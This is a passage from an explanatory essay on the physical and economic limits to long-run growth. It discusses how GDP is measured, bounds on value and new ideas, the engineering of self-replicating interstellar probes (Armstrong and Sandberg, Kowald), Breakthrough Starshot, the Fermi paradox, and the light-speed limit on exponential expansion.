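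This record is weak evidence about a world at its energy ceiling, mainly because energy use rose throughout. Nobody has seen the world economy grow for long on a fixed energy supply. Progress has also slowed, from about 2% a year in the decade before 2019 to an average of 1.3% since, as Power Technology reports. According to the IEA's *Global progress on energy efficiency picks up in 2025*, industry accounted for about two-thirds of the growth in final energy demand since 2019, and its efficiency gains have slowed sharply.

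Some past gains cannot continue indefinitely. According to Murphy, LED lamps are already within a factor of three of the theoretical limit for white light. Shifting from manufacturing to services also brings only a one-time gain. Suppose services use a tenth as much energy per dollar as manufacturing, and each makes up half the economy. If services took over completely, energy use per dollar would fall 5.5-fold, equal to about 170 years of improvement at 1% a year. Further improvement would then require services to produce more value per joule.

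Figures for single countries can exaggerate decoupling. Murphy cites a study of Switzerland in which much of the apparent improvement came from moving industry abroad. World totals avoid this problem, but they cover only a 2.3-fold rise in output per joule over 75 years. Improvement of 1% a year for a thousand years would be a 21,000-fold rise.

### How statisticians measure real output

Concerts and computers have no common physical unit, so statisticians add up what people spend and use a price index to remove the effect of price changes. In Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, the basic formula for growth in real consumption is

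growth = sum of (each good's share of spending × growth in its quantity)

If a good takes 20% of spending, a 1% rise in its quantity adds 0.2% to total output. Statisticians update the shares regularly and link the yearly results into a chained index. Keeping the old prices instead can give absurd results. Trammell points out that if someone turned the oceans into orange juice, the economy would seem to have grown enormously at those prices.

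The music-lesson example shows how much the choice of measure matters. The table keeps energy use constant and energy's share of spending at 1%. Its third column shows how many times over the household could afford its original energy and lessons together.

| Growth in lessons | Price of the household's energy | Original purchases it could afford | Chained index |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | $1 | 1× | 1× |
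| 10× | $10 | 9× | 10× |
| 100× | $100 | 50× | 95× |
| 10,000× | $10,000 | 99× | 9,100× |
| 1,000,000× | $1,000,000 | 100× | 870,000× |

The third column never passes 100, because each copy of the original purchases includes some of the scarce energy. In general,

copies affordable ≤ (energy available ÷ energy per copy) ÷ energy's share of spending

If growth means being able to buy more of today's goods, Murphy is right that it would end once energy's share of the economy could fall no further. But the chained index would still rise as long as the lessons kept improving.

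### Growth rates that hide what is happening

A fast-growing good can lose almost all its weight in the index if its price falls faster than its output grows. Suppose an economy produces only computation and concerts. Computation grows tenfold every decade, or 26% a year, while concerts grow by 1% a year. Suppose also that each time computation becomes ten times more plentiful relative to concerts, its relative price falls a hundredfold, so spending on it relative to concerts falls to a tenth of what it was.

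| Year | Amount of computation | Computation's share of spending | Measured growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 50% | 13% |
| 10 | 10× | 10% | 3.5% |
| 20 | 100× | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| 50 | 100,000× | 0.002% | 1.0% |

After 50 years there is 100,000 times as much computation, but measured output has risen only 3.3-fold. Measured growth has fallen from 13% to 1% a year, even though growth in neither good has slowed. Jones and Tonetti call slowly improving tasks, such as the concerts, "weak links", and find that these tasks make growth accelerate remarkably slowly as automation spreads.

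Real output can also grow while physical quantities stay fixed. Suppose people spend half their money on food and half on medicine, and the quantities of food and pills never change. If the pills become 4% more effective each year and statisticians count that as 4% more medicine, real output grows by 2% a year. Growth continues as long as the pills keep improving and people keep spending half their money on them.

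New goods make comparisons over long periods even harder. When a product first goes on sale, some buyers would have paid far more than its price, and the usual statistics miss most of that gain. Surveys could in principle measure it. But Trammell points out that even with better measurement, real output depends on the order in which things happen, unless everyone has the same tastes and divides their spending in the same proportions at every income.

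For example, a hypothetical economy produces only food, and its output grows by 5% a year. Then somebody invents the string quartet. People are better off, but performances grow by only 1% a year and gradually take up nearly all spending, so measured growth falls towards 1%. If quartets later vanish, people have exactly as much food as if nobody had ever invented them, but measured output is lower. A claim that people are 400 million times richer after a thousand years of 2% growth therefore has no fixed meaning without the history of what they bought.

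Trammell also shows that measured growth can stay steady while the quantity of goods explodes. Anyone can now open as many digital copies of *The Canterbury Tales* as they like, but readers spend their money on new books. In a model where every product eventually becomes free and unlimited, measured growth stays constant because spending keeps moving to newer products. Trammell gives about a 1-in-3 chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural beaches or human contact, will permanently hold back GDP before its growth rate has risen more than tenfold. If a government banned people from renting out beaches, it would remove that bottleneck from the statistics, which would raise measured growth but make life worse.

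### Whether people could run out of new ideas

For value to keep rising on fixed energy, people must keep finding better ways to use that energy. The economist Paul Romer argued that they are in no danger of running out of new ways, because simple ingredients can be combined in so many ways. The periodic table has about 100 elements, so a recipe that merely includes or leaves out each one has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions. That is about 10³⁰, or almost 3 trillion for every second since the Big Bang, before anyone chooses amounts or temperatures.

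In 1998 Martin Weitzman built a growth model in which new ideas come from combining old ones. The number of possible combinations soon grows faster than any exponential, so economic growth depends on how much effort people can put into developing them.

A huge number of recipes is useful only if some are much better than the ones people already have. Charles Jones has studied how good the best of many random recipes would be. Suppose that recipes become ten times rarer with each extra point of quality. The best of a million recipes then scores about 6, and the best of a trillion about 12, so doubling the best score requires squaring the number of recipes. Doubling the number of ingredients squares the number of recipes, so if the number of ingredients grows by 2% a year, the best possible quality does too.

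Somebody still has to find the best recipe. With 399 ingredients there are about 10¹²⁰ combinations, roughly the number of bits that Krauss and Starkman think any civilisation could ever process. If the number of ingredients started at 100 and grew 2% a year, it would reach 399 in 70 years. Researchers do not test recipes blindly, and a good theory can rule out almost all of them at once. But for growth to continue forever, those shortcuts would have to keep improving forever.

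### Limits on how valuable anything could be

In *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, Sandberg and Manheim (2021) argue that value must eventually stop rising. A finite region can hold only a finite amount of information, so its contents can be arranged in only finitely many ways, and at least one arrangement must have the highest value. The Progress Forum essay *This can go on pt 2* objects that it would be strange for physics to include a constant for the most value an atom can produce, but the argument doesn't require one. Similarly, chess has a best strategy because it has a finite number of positions, even though the rules don't specify that strategy.

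A limit based on counting arrangements, however, would be extremely distant. Sandberg and Manheim calculate that the region people could reach within 100,000 years could store 10¹³⁴ bits, enough to record a number with 3 × 10¹³³ digits. If value could be as large as that number, 2% growth could continue for about 10¹³⁵ years. They doubt that anyone would value a stored number for its size, so they also calculate what the galaxy could produce if all its mass were turned into people.

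| Each person's output per year | Average growth rate over 100,000 years | Years to get there at 2% growth |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0.08% | 3,800 |
| Today's world output | 0.1% | 4,700 |
| 10¹⁰⁰ dollars | 0.3% | 14,700 |

The last column ignores travel time. The calculation assumes that even the galaxy's dark matter could be turned into people, but leaving it out would make each date only about 140 years earlier. The averages are consistent with several thousand years of fast growth followed by almost none, but they show that 2% growth could not last 100,000 years unless each person produced vastly more than 10¹⁰⁰ dollars a year.

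Physics does not set the value of a person's output at 10¹⁰⁰ dollars or any other figure, but biology may do so indirectly. *A Resolution of St. Petersburg Paradox* (2021) describes an argument that satisfaction must level off because nerve cells can fire only so fast. It also gives the reply that any particular limit would be subjective and differ from person to person. This reply is a good reason not to name a figure, but it does not show that satisfaction can rise without limit.

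GDP could keep growing even if there were a limit to how satisfied people could be. In Trammell's example, people can get only so much satisfaction from food and from quartets, yet measured output keeps growing by 1% a year. Real output could continue to rise long after people had stopped noticing any improvement.

### One atom, one world economy

Karnofsky explains that the claim that every atom would have to support today's whole economy refers to an average, so no single atom has to contain an economy's worth of production. If one person had an experience worth 10⁷¹ times today's world output, the economy would average several of today's economies per atom in the galaxy, even though the experience needed only the 10²⁸ atoms in that person's body.

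*This can go on pt 2* argues that intuition is no guide to whether economic value can rise without more energy. Output per person in the United States is more than 150 times what it was in ancient societies. An ancient Egyptian might imagine farmers growing five times as much food and scribes copying five times as many manuscripts, but would struggle to imagine the new goods behind the remaining thirtyfold increase. However, a 150-fold rise is only about two orders of magnitude, and Karnofsky's example requires 71.

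If an experience "worth 10⁷¹ economies" is one that a person could exchange for that many copies of today's output, the energy formula rules it out. Even the Sun's whole energy output, with a threefold gain in efficiency, would be enough to make only about 6 × 10¹³ copies. With energy at 1% of spending, total income could buy at most 6 × 10¹⁵ copies, a level that 2% growth would reach in about 1,800 years. A chained index could still reach 10⁷¹, but that figure would be a much weaker guide to how well anyone lived.

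Digital minds, which would run on computers, could raise the limits considerably because they would not need food and many more of them could live on the same energy. If a mind needs 10¹⁵ operations a second and computers reach the Landauer limit at ten erasures per operation, today's world energy use could support 6 × 10¹⁷ minds, about 75 million times the present population. That increase alone would allow 900 years of growth at 2%. After that, further growth would require each mind's life to become more valuable without using more computation.

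The limits of human nerve cells would not apply to such minds, and nobody knows how much better than human lives theirs could be. But Karnofsky doubts that they would spend thousands of years improving their lives by 2% a year. A civilisation that understood what makes experiences valuable would probably rearrange its matter and get close to the limit quickly.

Designers might also be able to change what digital minds want. Prices depend on what buyers want, so real output would then depend partly on the designers' choices. If they made every mind completely content with what it had, nobody would pay for anything better and growth would end, however much energy was left.

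## What it would take to reach another star or galaxy

A civilisation that already used all the Sun's light could get more power by burning the Sun's matter faster or by going to other stars. The nearest star system, Alpha Centauri, is 4.4 light-years away, and the nearest large galaxy, Andromeda, is 2.5 million light-years away. A craft would have to reach a high speed, survive the trip, slow down, and then build an industry from local materials. Armstrong and Sandberg have worked through these steps for travel between galaxies. They would power the launches with a Dyson swarm, built by dismantling Mercury.

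### The replicator

A whole factory would be too heavy to send, so Armstrong and Sandberg propose sending a replicator, a machine that builds copies of itself and other equipment from local materials. Their upper limit for its weight is 500 tonnes, a figure from a cautious 1980 design by the engineer Robert Freitas. His fusion-powered machine would take 500 years to copy itself, mostly because it would collect fuel so slowly.

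Armstrong and Sandberg look at living things to estimate how small a replicator could be. The bacterium *E. coli* copies itself and weighs less than a trillionth of a gram. An acorn can weigh as little as one gram, and it grows into a tree that uses sunlight to make more acorns. They settle on 30 grams for a replicator, including its computer and arms. The instructions would add little weight, since by one estimate three grams of DNA could hold all the data in the human world at the time.

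But the acorn is weak evidence that such a small machine could work. It grows in soil that other organisms made, with air, water and mild temperatures. A replicator on an asteroid would have none of these, and it would also have to make computers and rockets, which no plant does.

### Launching the probe

A rocket that carried fuel both to speed up and to slow down would be impractically heavy. Armstrong and Sandberg therefore propose accelerating the probe with a fixed launcher, which could be a coilgun (a long line of electromagnets that pull the probe along in turn) or a laser that pushes on a reflective sail. The probe still has to carry its braking fuel, which makes up almost all of its launch mass.

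The relativistic rocket equation shows how much fuel it needs:

Δv = c × tanh((u ÷ c) × ln(m₀ ÷ m₁))

Here Δv is the change in speed, c is the speed of light, u is the effective speed of the exhaust, m₀ is the mass before the burn and m₁ is the mass after it. The function tanh never exceeds 1, so no amount of fuel can take a rocket past light speed. Solving for the masses gives

m₀ ÷ m₁ = ((c + Δv) ÷ (c − Δv))^(c ÷ 2u)

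Armstrong and Sandberg's fusion rocket expels exhaust at 8.4% of light speed, so the exponent is 5.93. For a probe slowing from 80% of light speed to a stop, the fraction is 1.8 ÷ 0.2, or 9. Before braking, the probe must therefore have 9 to the power of 5.93, or about 450,000, times the mass it delivers. A 30-gram replicator needs a probe of 13.6 tonnes, which they round up to 15.

| Braking rocket | Exhaust speed (light = 100%) | Launch speed (light = 100%) | Launch mass | Energy of motion |
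|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 4% | 50% | 35 tonnes | 4.9 × 10²⁰ J |
| Fusion | 8.4% | 80% | 15 tonnes | 9.0 × 10²⁰ J |
| Antimatter | 57% | 99% | 5 kg | 2.7 × 10¹⁸ J |

Each rocket suits a different speed. A fission probe launched at 99% of light speed would have to weigh more than Jupiter.

A probe's kinetic energy is (γ − 1)mc², where γ is 1 ÷ √(1 − v²/c²). At 80% of light speed, γ is 1.67, so the 15-tonne probe carries 9 × 10²⁰ joules, about as much energy as the world now uses in 1.4 years.

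A Dyson swarm could supply enough energy in about six hours to send two probes to every galaxy within reach at 80% of light speed. There are some 760 million such galaxies, and the probes would need 1.4 × 10³⁰ joules in total. Armstrong and Sandberg again assume that a third of the Sun's 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts is usable and that the launcher transfers half of that to the probes, which leaves 6.3 × 10²⁵ watts.

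Both the fuel and the launch energy rise in proportion to the replicator's mass. The table shows, for each speed, how long the launcher would need the Sun's whole output to send probes to every galaxy reachable at that speed.

| Replicator | Fission, 50% of light speed | Fusion, 80% | Antimatter, 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 grams | 30 minutes | 6 hours | 2.3 hours |
| 1 tonne | 1.9 years | 23 years | 9 years |
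| 500 tonnes | 940 years | 11,400 years | 4,400 years |

Even 11,400 years of collecting energy is short compared with the flight, so the energy argument still holds for a 500-tonne replicator, which is 17 million times heavier than the one in the main design. Fuel could still run out, because fission probes carrying replicators this heavy would need about 40,000 times as much uranium as Armstrong and Sandberg estimate Mercury contains.

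The antimatter column also assumes very efficient fuel factories. If they turned only a thousandth of their energy into antimatter fuel, making the fuel for the 30-gram replicators would take about another week of the Sun's output, and if they turned only a millionth, it would take 19 years.

Armstrong and Sandberg do not design the launcher in detail, but it would have to be very long. A probe under constant acceleration a reaches launch speed after a distance of (γ − 1)c² ÷ a. At 1,000 times Earth's gravity, reaching 80% of light speed would require a launcher 41 times the distance from Earth to the Sun. A lower acceleration would require a longer launcher.

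### Dust, radiation and time

At 99% of light speed, a dust grain about a hundredth of a millimetre wide hits with 800,000 joules, about as much energy as a grenade. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a probe can survive anything smaller and repair the damage. The number of probes to launch so that one should arrive is

R = exp(d × A × ρ)

where d is the distance, A is the area of the probe's front and ρ is the number of dangerous grains per unit of volume. With a front of one square centimetre, R is about 31 for the most distant galaxies reachable at that speed, and they allow 40 probes per galaxy. At the slower speeds, they allow two.

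Because the formula is exponential, small errors in its inputs greatly change the result. If each probe had a front of ten square centimetres instead of one, the most distant galaxies would need about 700 trillion probes each. One square centimetre is also far too narrow for the heavier probes, since 35 tonnes of uranium would have to form a rod 18 kilometres long. An equally tough probe with a front of one square metre, travelling at 99% of light speed, would on average cover only about 400,000 light-years before a fatal hit, less than a fifth of the way to Andromeda.

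Armstrong and Sandberg list dust among the weakest parts of their design. They say ten times as much large dust would make it difficult to leave the Local Group, the small cluster of galaxies around the Milky Way. By their formula, though, the one-centimetre probe would still travel 380 million light-years on average. The probe's width is a bigger problem than the amount of dust, and a probe of any realistic width would need a shield.

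A heavier design might put a one-tonne payload behind 10 to 50 tonnes of shielding and fly at 90% of light speed. Its sensors would detect clumps of matter so that it could steer around them. Lasers would strip electrons from approaching dust so that a magnetic field could push it aside, and a thick front plate would absorb the rest. Many of these parts could fail, so the builders might send 100 to 1,000 probes to each galaxy. Launching a trillion 50-tonne probes would take about three years of the Sun's output, or 0.1% of it for 3,000 years. The Sun could therefore supply enough energy for even a much more cautious design, provided that the probe can stop without carrying fuel, since a fusion rocket would need a mass of 38 million tonnes at launch to stop the payload alone.

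The thin hydrogen between galaxies also becomes dangerous radiation at these speeds. At the average density of ordinary matter in the universe, about one atom in four cubic metres, an unshielded chip moving at 80% of light speed would absorb more than 100 joules per kilogram each year. Radiation-hardened chips typically fail after absorbing about 10,000 joules per kilogram, so even a hardened chip would last less than a century without shielding. Between one and two metres of water, or an equal weight of something denser, would stop most of these particles.

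The equipment would have to last much longer than any machine people have built. A trip of a billion light-years at 80% of light speed takes 750 million years by the probe's own clock. An inert probe has fewer parts that can wear out, but it can't steer or repair itself. An active one needs spare material, tools to make new parts, and power. A tonne of uranium-238 would supply only about a tenth of a watt of heat, but would keep doing so for billions of years.

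Aiming is difficult too. People see a galaxy a billion light-years away as it was a billion years ago, and the probe would take another 1.25 billion years to get there. If the galaxy drifted sideways at 300 kilometres a second, it would move more than 2 million light-years over those 2.25 billion years. Astronomers could predict some of the drift, and the probe could correct for the rest. If the probe were halfway there and on course to miss by a million light-years, correcting its course would use about 3% of its mass as fusion fuel. But its telescope and engine would have to still work after hundreds of millions of years.

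### Stopping

The fission rocket depends on burning 90% of its uranium, which Armstrong and Sandberg admit may be their least conservative assumption. If it burned only 50%, the launch mass would rise from 31 tonnes to about 3,500 tonnes.

Their rocket also expels its own structure as exhaust until only the 30-gram replicator is left. Fission can't work at that size, because a bare sphere of uranium-235 needs about 50 kilograms to sustain a chain reaction. When the rocket had shrunk to 50 kilograms, it would still be moving at 29% of light speed. Materials that reflect or slow neutrons would lower the minimum, but not to a few grams. To stop with 50 kilograms left, the rocket would have to weigh about 58,000 tonnes at launch, and launching the whole fleet would take 34 days of the Sun's output instead of half an hour. This makes the six-hour figure look too precise, but it hardly weakens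 the case that a Dyson swarm could supply the energy.

Fuel decay is harder to overcome. On a trip of a billion light-years at half of light speed, more than four-fifths of the uranium-235 would decay before arrival. The probe could carry uranium-238 or thorium, which last much longer, and turn them into usable fuel at the end, but that requires a more complicated reactor. The fusion rocket burns tritium, half of which decays into helium-3 every 12 years. Helium-3 also fuses with deuterium and releases slightly more energy, but the reaction needs a much higher temperature.

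A magnetic sail could avoid most of these problems. A loop of superconducting wire would create a large magnetic field around the probe, and the field would push against charged particles in the gas ahead. The sail brakes less well as the probe slows down, so a fusion rocket would still be needed to finish the braking. If the sail slowed the probe from 80% to 5% of light speed, the rocket could do this with a starting mass of only 54 grams, not counting the sail. Armstrong and Sandberg leave magnetic sails out of their calculations to keep their assumptions cautious.

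The expansion of the universe also slows a coasting probe relative to the galaxies it passes. For the most distant targets, Armstrong and Sandberg consider one-kilogram probes without braking rockets, which would arrive with little speed left but take far longer.

### Building an industry from rock

After landing, the replicator would mine an asteroid, collect sunlight and make larger machines. Armstrong and Sandberg expect it to build another Dyson swarm and send probes to nearly every star in the galaxy at once. Probes would then need only two or three successive launches to get from home to any star the civilisation could ever reach.

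*Galactic exploration by directed self-replicating probes* (Barlow, 2012) describes a less compact system. Robots explore the new star system and gather materials, a "slow assembler" turns these into parts, and a large factory uses the parts to make new robots and assemblers. Barlow estimates that this would take about 1,000 years. Freitas's version of such a probe weighs about 10 million tonnes, including fuel.

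Ellery (2025), an engineer at Carleton University, argues in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* that a self-replicating machine could make much of its equipment from ordinary rock. Ellery thinks the Moon would be a good site for its factories and that lunar materials would be enough to build a nuclear reactor like Magnox, a 1950s British design that runs on natural uranium and so needs no enrichment plant. Ellery expects self-replicating machines to appear within about a century of the invention of radio, and possibly before engines for interstellar flight.

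Choosing old, simple technology makes the problem easier, and a reactor built in the 1950s is a more convincing starting point than an acorn. Computers are harder, since a replicator would have to do the work of today's worldwide chip industry to replace its own. It could carry a stock of chips for the first few generations of machines, or use slower chips that are easier to make. Nobody has yet built a machine that can copy itself from raw rock.

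### Whether copying errors would stop the spread

The main objection to replicators in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* (Kowald, 2016) is that each copy may be slightly worse than the last. A worn cutting tool makes a less accurate cutting tool, which makes an even worse one. Kowald calls the eventual breakdown an "error catastrophe", a term from biology. It could happen even if the replicator's software stayed perfect.

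In Kowald's simple model, each self-replicating probe keeps a fraction q of its parent's quality, so after n generations quality has fallen to qⁿ of the original. Copying takes longer as quality falls, and stops at 10%. If each copy loses 5%, copying stops after 45 generations. With stars five light-years apart and probes moving at 1% of light speed, the first 100 light-years take 29,000 years and the next 100 take 114,000. The probes never spread beyond 225 light-years.

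The limit depends heavily on how good the copies are and how far each probe travels.

| Quality lost per copy | Generations before failure | Reach with 5-light-year trips | Reach with 100-light-year trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 225 light-years | 4,500 light-years |
| 1% | 229 | 1,150 light-years | 23,000 light-years |
| 0.1% | 2,300 | 11,500 light-years | 230,000 light-years |

Barlow's probes travel up to 100 light-years at a time and would need about 1,000 generations to explore the galaxy, so each copy could lose no more than about 0.23%. If copying happened only once per launch, the two or three launches in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan would cause no trouble. But growing from 30 grams to half the mass of Mercury takes about 82 doublings, so machines that multiplied by copying themselves would pass Kowald's limit of 45 generations before finishing their first swarm.

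The errors may not build up in the first place. Living cells have been copying themselves for billions of years because their machinery is accurate enough for the error rate to level off. Kowald agrees that engineers could design a replicator with the same property. For example, it could measure each new part against the wavelength of a laser instead of against an older part, so an error in one generation would not carry over to the next.

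Kowald replies that nobody would choose more accurate copying, because the extra checks slow it down and designers who live for a few thousand years at most would want quick results from nearby stars. This claim about motives has to hold for every civilisation that ever builds replicators. A single patient group, or one whose members were long-lived machines, could choose the more accurate design. Kowald has found a real engineering problem but has not given a strong reason to think it would stop everyone.

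Earlier debates dealt mostly with the danger that self-replicating probes might mutate and consume the galaxy. In 1983 the astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman warned of this and argued that a wise civilisation would never build them. Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, replied that exploring the galaxy would take about 10¹¹ copies, far fewer than the roughly 10¹⁶ cell divisions a human body goes through in a lifetime, often without developing cancer. Wiley also noted that computers already copy data with almost no uncorrected errors. Barlow suggested sending most stars a probe that could explore but not reproduce, which would cut the number of probes able to reproduce about 1,000-fold.

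These measures would help against runaway mutants, but they do not address Kowald's later argument. Perfect data does not stop a cutting tool from wearing down, and Barlow's measure reduces the number of copies but not the number of generations.

### A slower trip to a nearby star

Reaching a nearby star is much easier if the travellers accept a longer trip. The table compares the trip to Alpha Centauri at three speeds.

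| Speed (light = 100%) | Travel time | Energy of motion of 10 kg | The same energy as world use over | Mass needed to stop 1 kg by fusion rocket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 440 years | 4.5 × 10¹³ J | 2 seconds | 1.1 kg |
| 10% | 44 years | 4.5 × 10¹⁵ J | 4 minutes | 3.3 kg |
| 80% | 5.5 years | 6 × 10¹⁷ J | 8 hours | 450,000 kg |

At the two lower speeds, a fusion rocket could both accelerate and brake without a launcher. For each kilogram delivered, it would need a starting mass of about 1.3 kilograms to travel at 1% of light speed, or 11 kilograms at 10%. Dust is also less dangerous, since a grain that hits at 10% of light speed has about 1/1,200 of the energy of one that hits at 99%.

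In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, Ivliev (2026) uses a 10-kilogram probe to argue that expansion could need few resources and no Dyson swarm. At 1% of light speed, such probes could cross the galaxy in about 10 million years, a thousandth of its age. Each probe could carry some spare parts, repair itself and build only part of its equipment from local materials. This is easier than full replication, but the stock of spare parts limits how far the probes can spread. The idea that a 10-kilogram machine could start an industry is also only a guess, which the energy figures don't support.

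### Where real projects stand

The best-known interstellar project, Breakthrough Starshot, is on hold. The investor Yuri Milner announced it in 2016 with a pledge of $100 million. Lasers on Earth would push sails weighing about a gram to 20% of light speed in ten minutes, and the sails would pass Alpha Centauri about 20 years later, with no way to stop.

Nobody is building the Starshot system, but accounts differ on whether the project failed. Scientific American's *How a Billionaire's Plan to Reach Another Star Fell Apart* describes the plan as abandoned and reports that most of the money never arrived. The physicist Philip Lubin, whose work inspired the project, said his group received less than $200,000 over eight years. Benford (2026), in *Starshot Is a Success (Part I)*, replies that the project paused in 2024 after completing its first phase, a search for problems that would make the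 idea impossible. Benford led the project's sail team for several years, so he knows its work in detail but is hardly neutral. He estimates that the first phase cost $25 million and rejects the magazine's figure of $4.5 million.

The lasers are the biggest obstacle. The plan needs 100 million of them working together to produce 100 gigawatts, but Scientific American reports that researchers have combined tens of lasers in a laboratory. Benford (2026), in *Starshot Is a Success (Part II)*, says the array is about five orders of magnitude beyond present technology in size and power. At the current price of about $100 per watt, the array would cost $10 trillion. The physicist Kelvin Long told Scientific American that the price must fall to between one and five cents per watt, and that a launch was probably 30 or 40 years away.

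A 100-gigawatt laser emits 6 × 10¹³ joules in ten minutes, and a one-gram sail moving at 20% of light speed has about 3% of that as kinetic energy. If Armstrong and Sandberg's launcher were equally inefficient, their six-hour estimate would rise to about four days.

Researchers have made more progress on the sail. *Scientific breakthrough could slash interstellar travel to 20 years* (Greenwood, 2026) describes a 2024 result, a reflective sheet 200 nanometres thick and 60 millimetres on each side, with more than a billion tiny features that control how it reflects light. A full sail about five metres wide would have more than 5,000 times the area, and it would have to stay flat and centred on the beam while accelerating at up to 40,000 times Earth's gravity. It could then turn edge-on to avoid most of the dust. Sending data home is also a serious problem. Benford gives a target of 100 kilobytes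 for the whole mission, which could take decades to transmit.

A much slower mission could launch sooner. *Fermi Explorer team plans to launch a probe* (Boyle, 2026) reports that a nonprofit group near Seattle is trying to raise $15 million to send a probe towards Alpha Centauri by the end of 2029. The trip would take about 80,000 years. According to *小型探测器拟2029年底前飞往半人马座α星* (张, 2026), the probe would carry at least one kilogram in a 10-centimetre cube and use solar power to drive its engine. Its average speed would be about 16 kilometres a second, or 0.0055% of light speed. The mission doesn't need a new kind of engine, but the probe would have to go about 180 times faster to reach even 1% of light speed.

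### Why nobody seems to have come

If people could spread through the galaxy, older civilisations should have been able to do it long ago. The physicist Enrico Fermi is supposed to have asked where they all were, and some writers take the lack of an answer as evidence that interstellar expansion is impossible. Armstrong and Sandberg make the puzzle harder by including other galaxies, since civilisations in about 2.6 million of them could have reached the Milky Way by now if they had set out two billion years ago at half the speed of light.

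Searches have found no alien technology so far. Ellery notes that infrared surveys have found no Dyson spheres, although dust around young or dying stars can look similar. NASA's Dawn spacecraft found no sign of alien machines on Vesta or Ceres, the two largest bodies in the asteroid belt. Most of the solar system's small bodies remain unexplored.

How much the silence counts against expansion depends on how likely silence would be if expansion were possible. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that expansion is possible. If they think there would be a one in three chance of silence even if it were possible, the silence should lower their estimate to 25%. If they think the chance of silence would be nine in ten, their estimate should fall only to 47%.

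One possible reason the sky looks empty is that intelligent life is too rare for anyone else to be close enough. Barlow points out that humanity's existence does not rule this out, because even if civilisations arose in only one galaxy in a billion, each would find itself in a galaxy that had produced one. Wiley estimates that there should be between 100 and 100 billion alien probes in the solar system now, assuming that at least 100,000 societies have arisen in the Milky Way. If none had arisen, there would be no probes, however easy they were to build.

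Civilisations might also expand without being noticed. Ivliev expects small, quiet probes to be more common than Dyson swarms. Armstrong and Sandberg think astronomers would probably miss a single swarm in a distant galaxy. Fast probes would give little warning. If a civilisation a billion light-years away launched probes at 99% of light speed, the light from the launch would reach Earth only about 10 million years before the probes.

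Armstrong and Sandberg are not convinced that advanced civilisations prefer to stay at home, because every group able to leave would have to make the same choice, or stronger groups would have to stop the rest. Some groups might want to explore, escape their rulers, survive a local disaster or claim resources before a rival did. This argument is strong if there are many civilisations, but weak if there are few or none.

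The silence is therefore evidence that at least one of three assumptions is wrong: that civilisations are common, that expansion is easy, and that expansion is visible. We cannot tell from the silence which one is wrong. We can infer even less from it about a single slow mission to a nearby star, because a 10-kilogram probe from another civilisation could have passed through the solar system last year without anyone noticing.

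## How much growth interstellar expansion could add

If people can settle other stars, total output could keep rising long after energy use in the solar system has reached its limit. But the number of stars within reach grows too slowly to sustain any fixed percentage growth rate.

### Why expansion cannot stay exponential

Suppose settlers spread in all directions at a steady speed v. After t years they have reached every star within a distance of vt. If there are n stars per cubic light-year, the number they have reached is

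N = (4π ÷ 3) × n × (vt)³

Doubling the time multiplies the number of stars by eight. The settlers add more stars each year than the year before, because the surface of the sphere keeps getting larger, but the total inside grows faster still. The percentage growth rate is

growth per year = 3 ÷ t

| Years since departure | Growth per year | Time until the number of stars next doubles |
|---|---|---|
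| 150 | 2% | 39 years |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 260 years |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 2,600 years |
| 1 million | 3 parts per million | 260,000 years |

Nachtrieb and Smith approach the same limit from the other side, by asking how fast a civilisation would have to spread to keep its energy use growing at a rate r. Since volume rises with the cube of the radius, the radius X has to grow by r ÷ 3 a year, so the edge must move at a speed of rX ÷ 3. That equals the speed of light, c, when

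X = 3c ÷ r

They call this the Asimov limit, after the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov. At 2% growth, a civilisation would reach it at a radius of 150 light-years. Their figures imply that it would then be using the light of about 55,000 Suns, some 550 years after it first used all the light of one. At 15% growth, it would reach the limit in 33 years, at a radius of only 20 light-years. An economy that doubled every year would reach it at 4.3 light-years, just short of Alpha Centauri.

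This assumes that people spread only as fast as their energy use requires. If they set out at light speed as soon as they were using all the Sun's output, and left the extra stars unused until they needed them, they could sustain 2% growth for almost 800 years instead of 550. After that, 2% growth would require more stars than they could have reached even at light speed.

The idea is older than Nachtrieb and Smith's paper. Wiley describes a 2002 calculation by McInnes, who called the limit a "light cage". With 1% growth from a sphere the size of Earth, the cage has a radius of 300 light-years, and a civilisation reaches it after 8,000 years. Mullan and Haqq-Misra give a date between 2900 and 3400 for a population growing by about 2% a year. With more recent population forecasts, their earliest date is about 2500, and in some forecasts the date never comes because the population shrinks.

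McInnes expected that at the cage either civilisation would collapse or people would agree to limit their numbers, according to *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014). The geometry doesn't require either outcome, because energy supply keeps rising after the cage, though by a smaller percentage each year. Families or firms could respond to rising prices without a central plan.

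People have also lived within fixed limits before. Dutil and Dumas (2007), in *Sustainability*, describe the Pacific island of Tikopia, whose people kept their population stable at about 1,300 between the years 1000 and 1800. Their harsh methods included infanticide and a rule that only first-born sons could have children. A small island is weak evidence about a civilisation of thousands of stars, but it shows that growth can end without collapse.

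Dutil and Dumas also conclude that energy limits hold growth over a million years to a few parts per million a year. That matches the rate of 3 ÷ t at the end of the period, but the average rate over the whole period could be higher. Going from today's energy use to all the starlight in the Milky Way within a million years would take average growth of about 56 parts per million a year.

### Slower craft, settling time and a flat galaxy

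Because the formula 3 ÷ t does not include the speed of the craft, slow settlers have the same percentage growth as fast ones after the same number of years, once they have reached a fair number of stars. But they have far fewer stars by then, and their growth is lower at any given distance from home. At 10% of light speed, 2% growth becomes impossible beyond 15 light-years, and the stars within that distance emit about 55 times as much light as the Sun. At 1% of light speed, the limit is 1.5 light-years. No other star is that close, so expansion could never support 2% growth.

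Settlers who travel from star to star also have to stop and build the next craft. *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (2019) gives the speed of the frontier as

frontier speed = d ÷ (d ÷ v + T)

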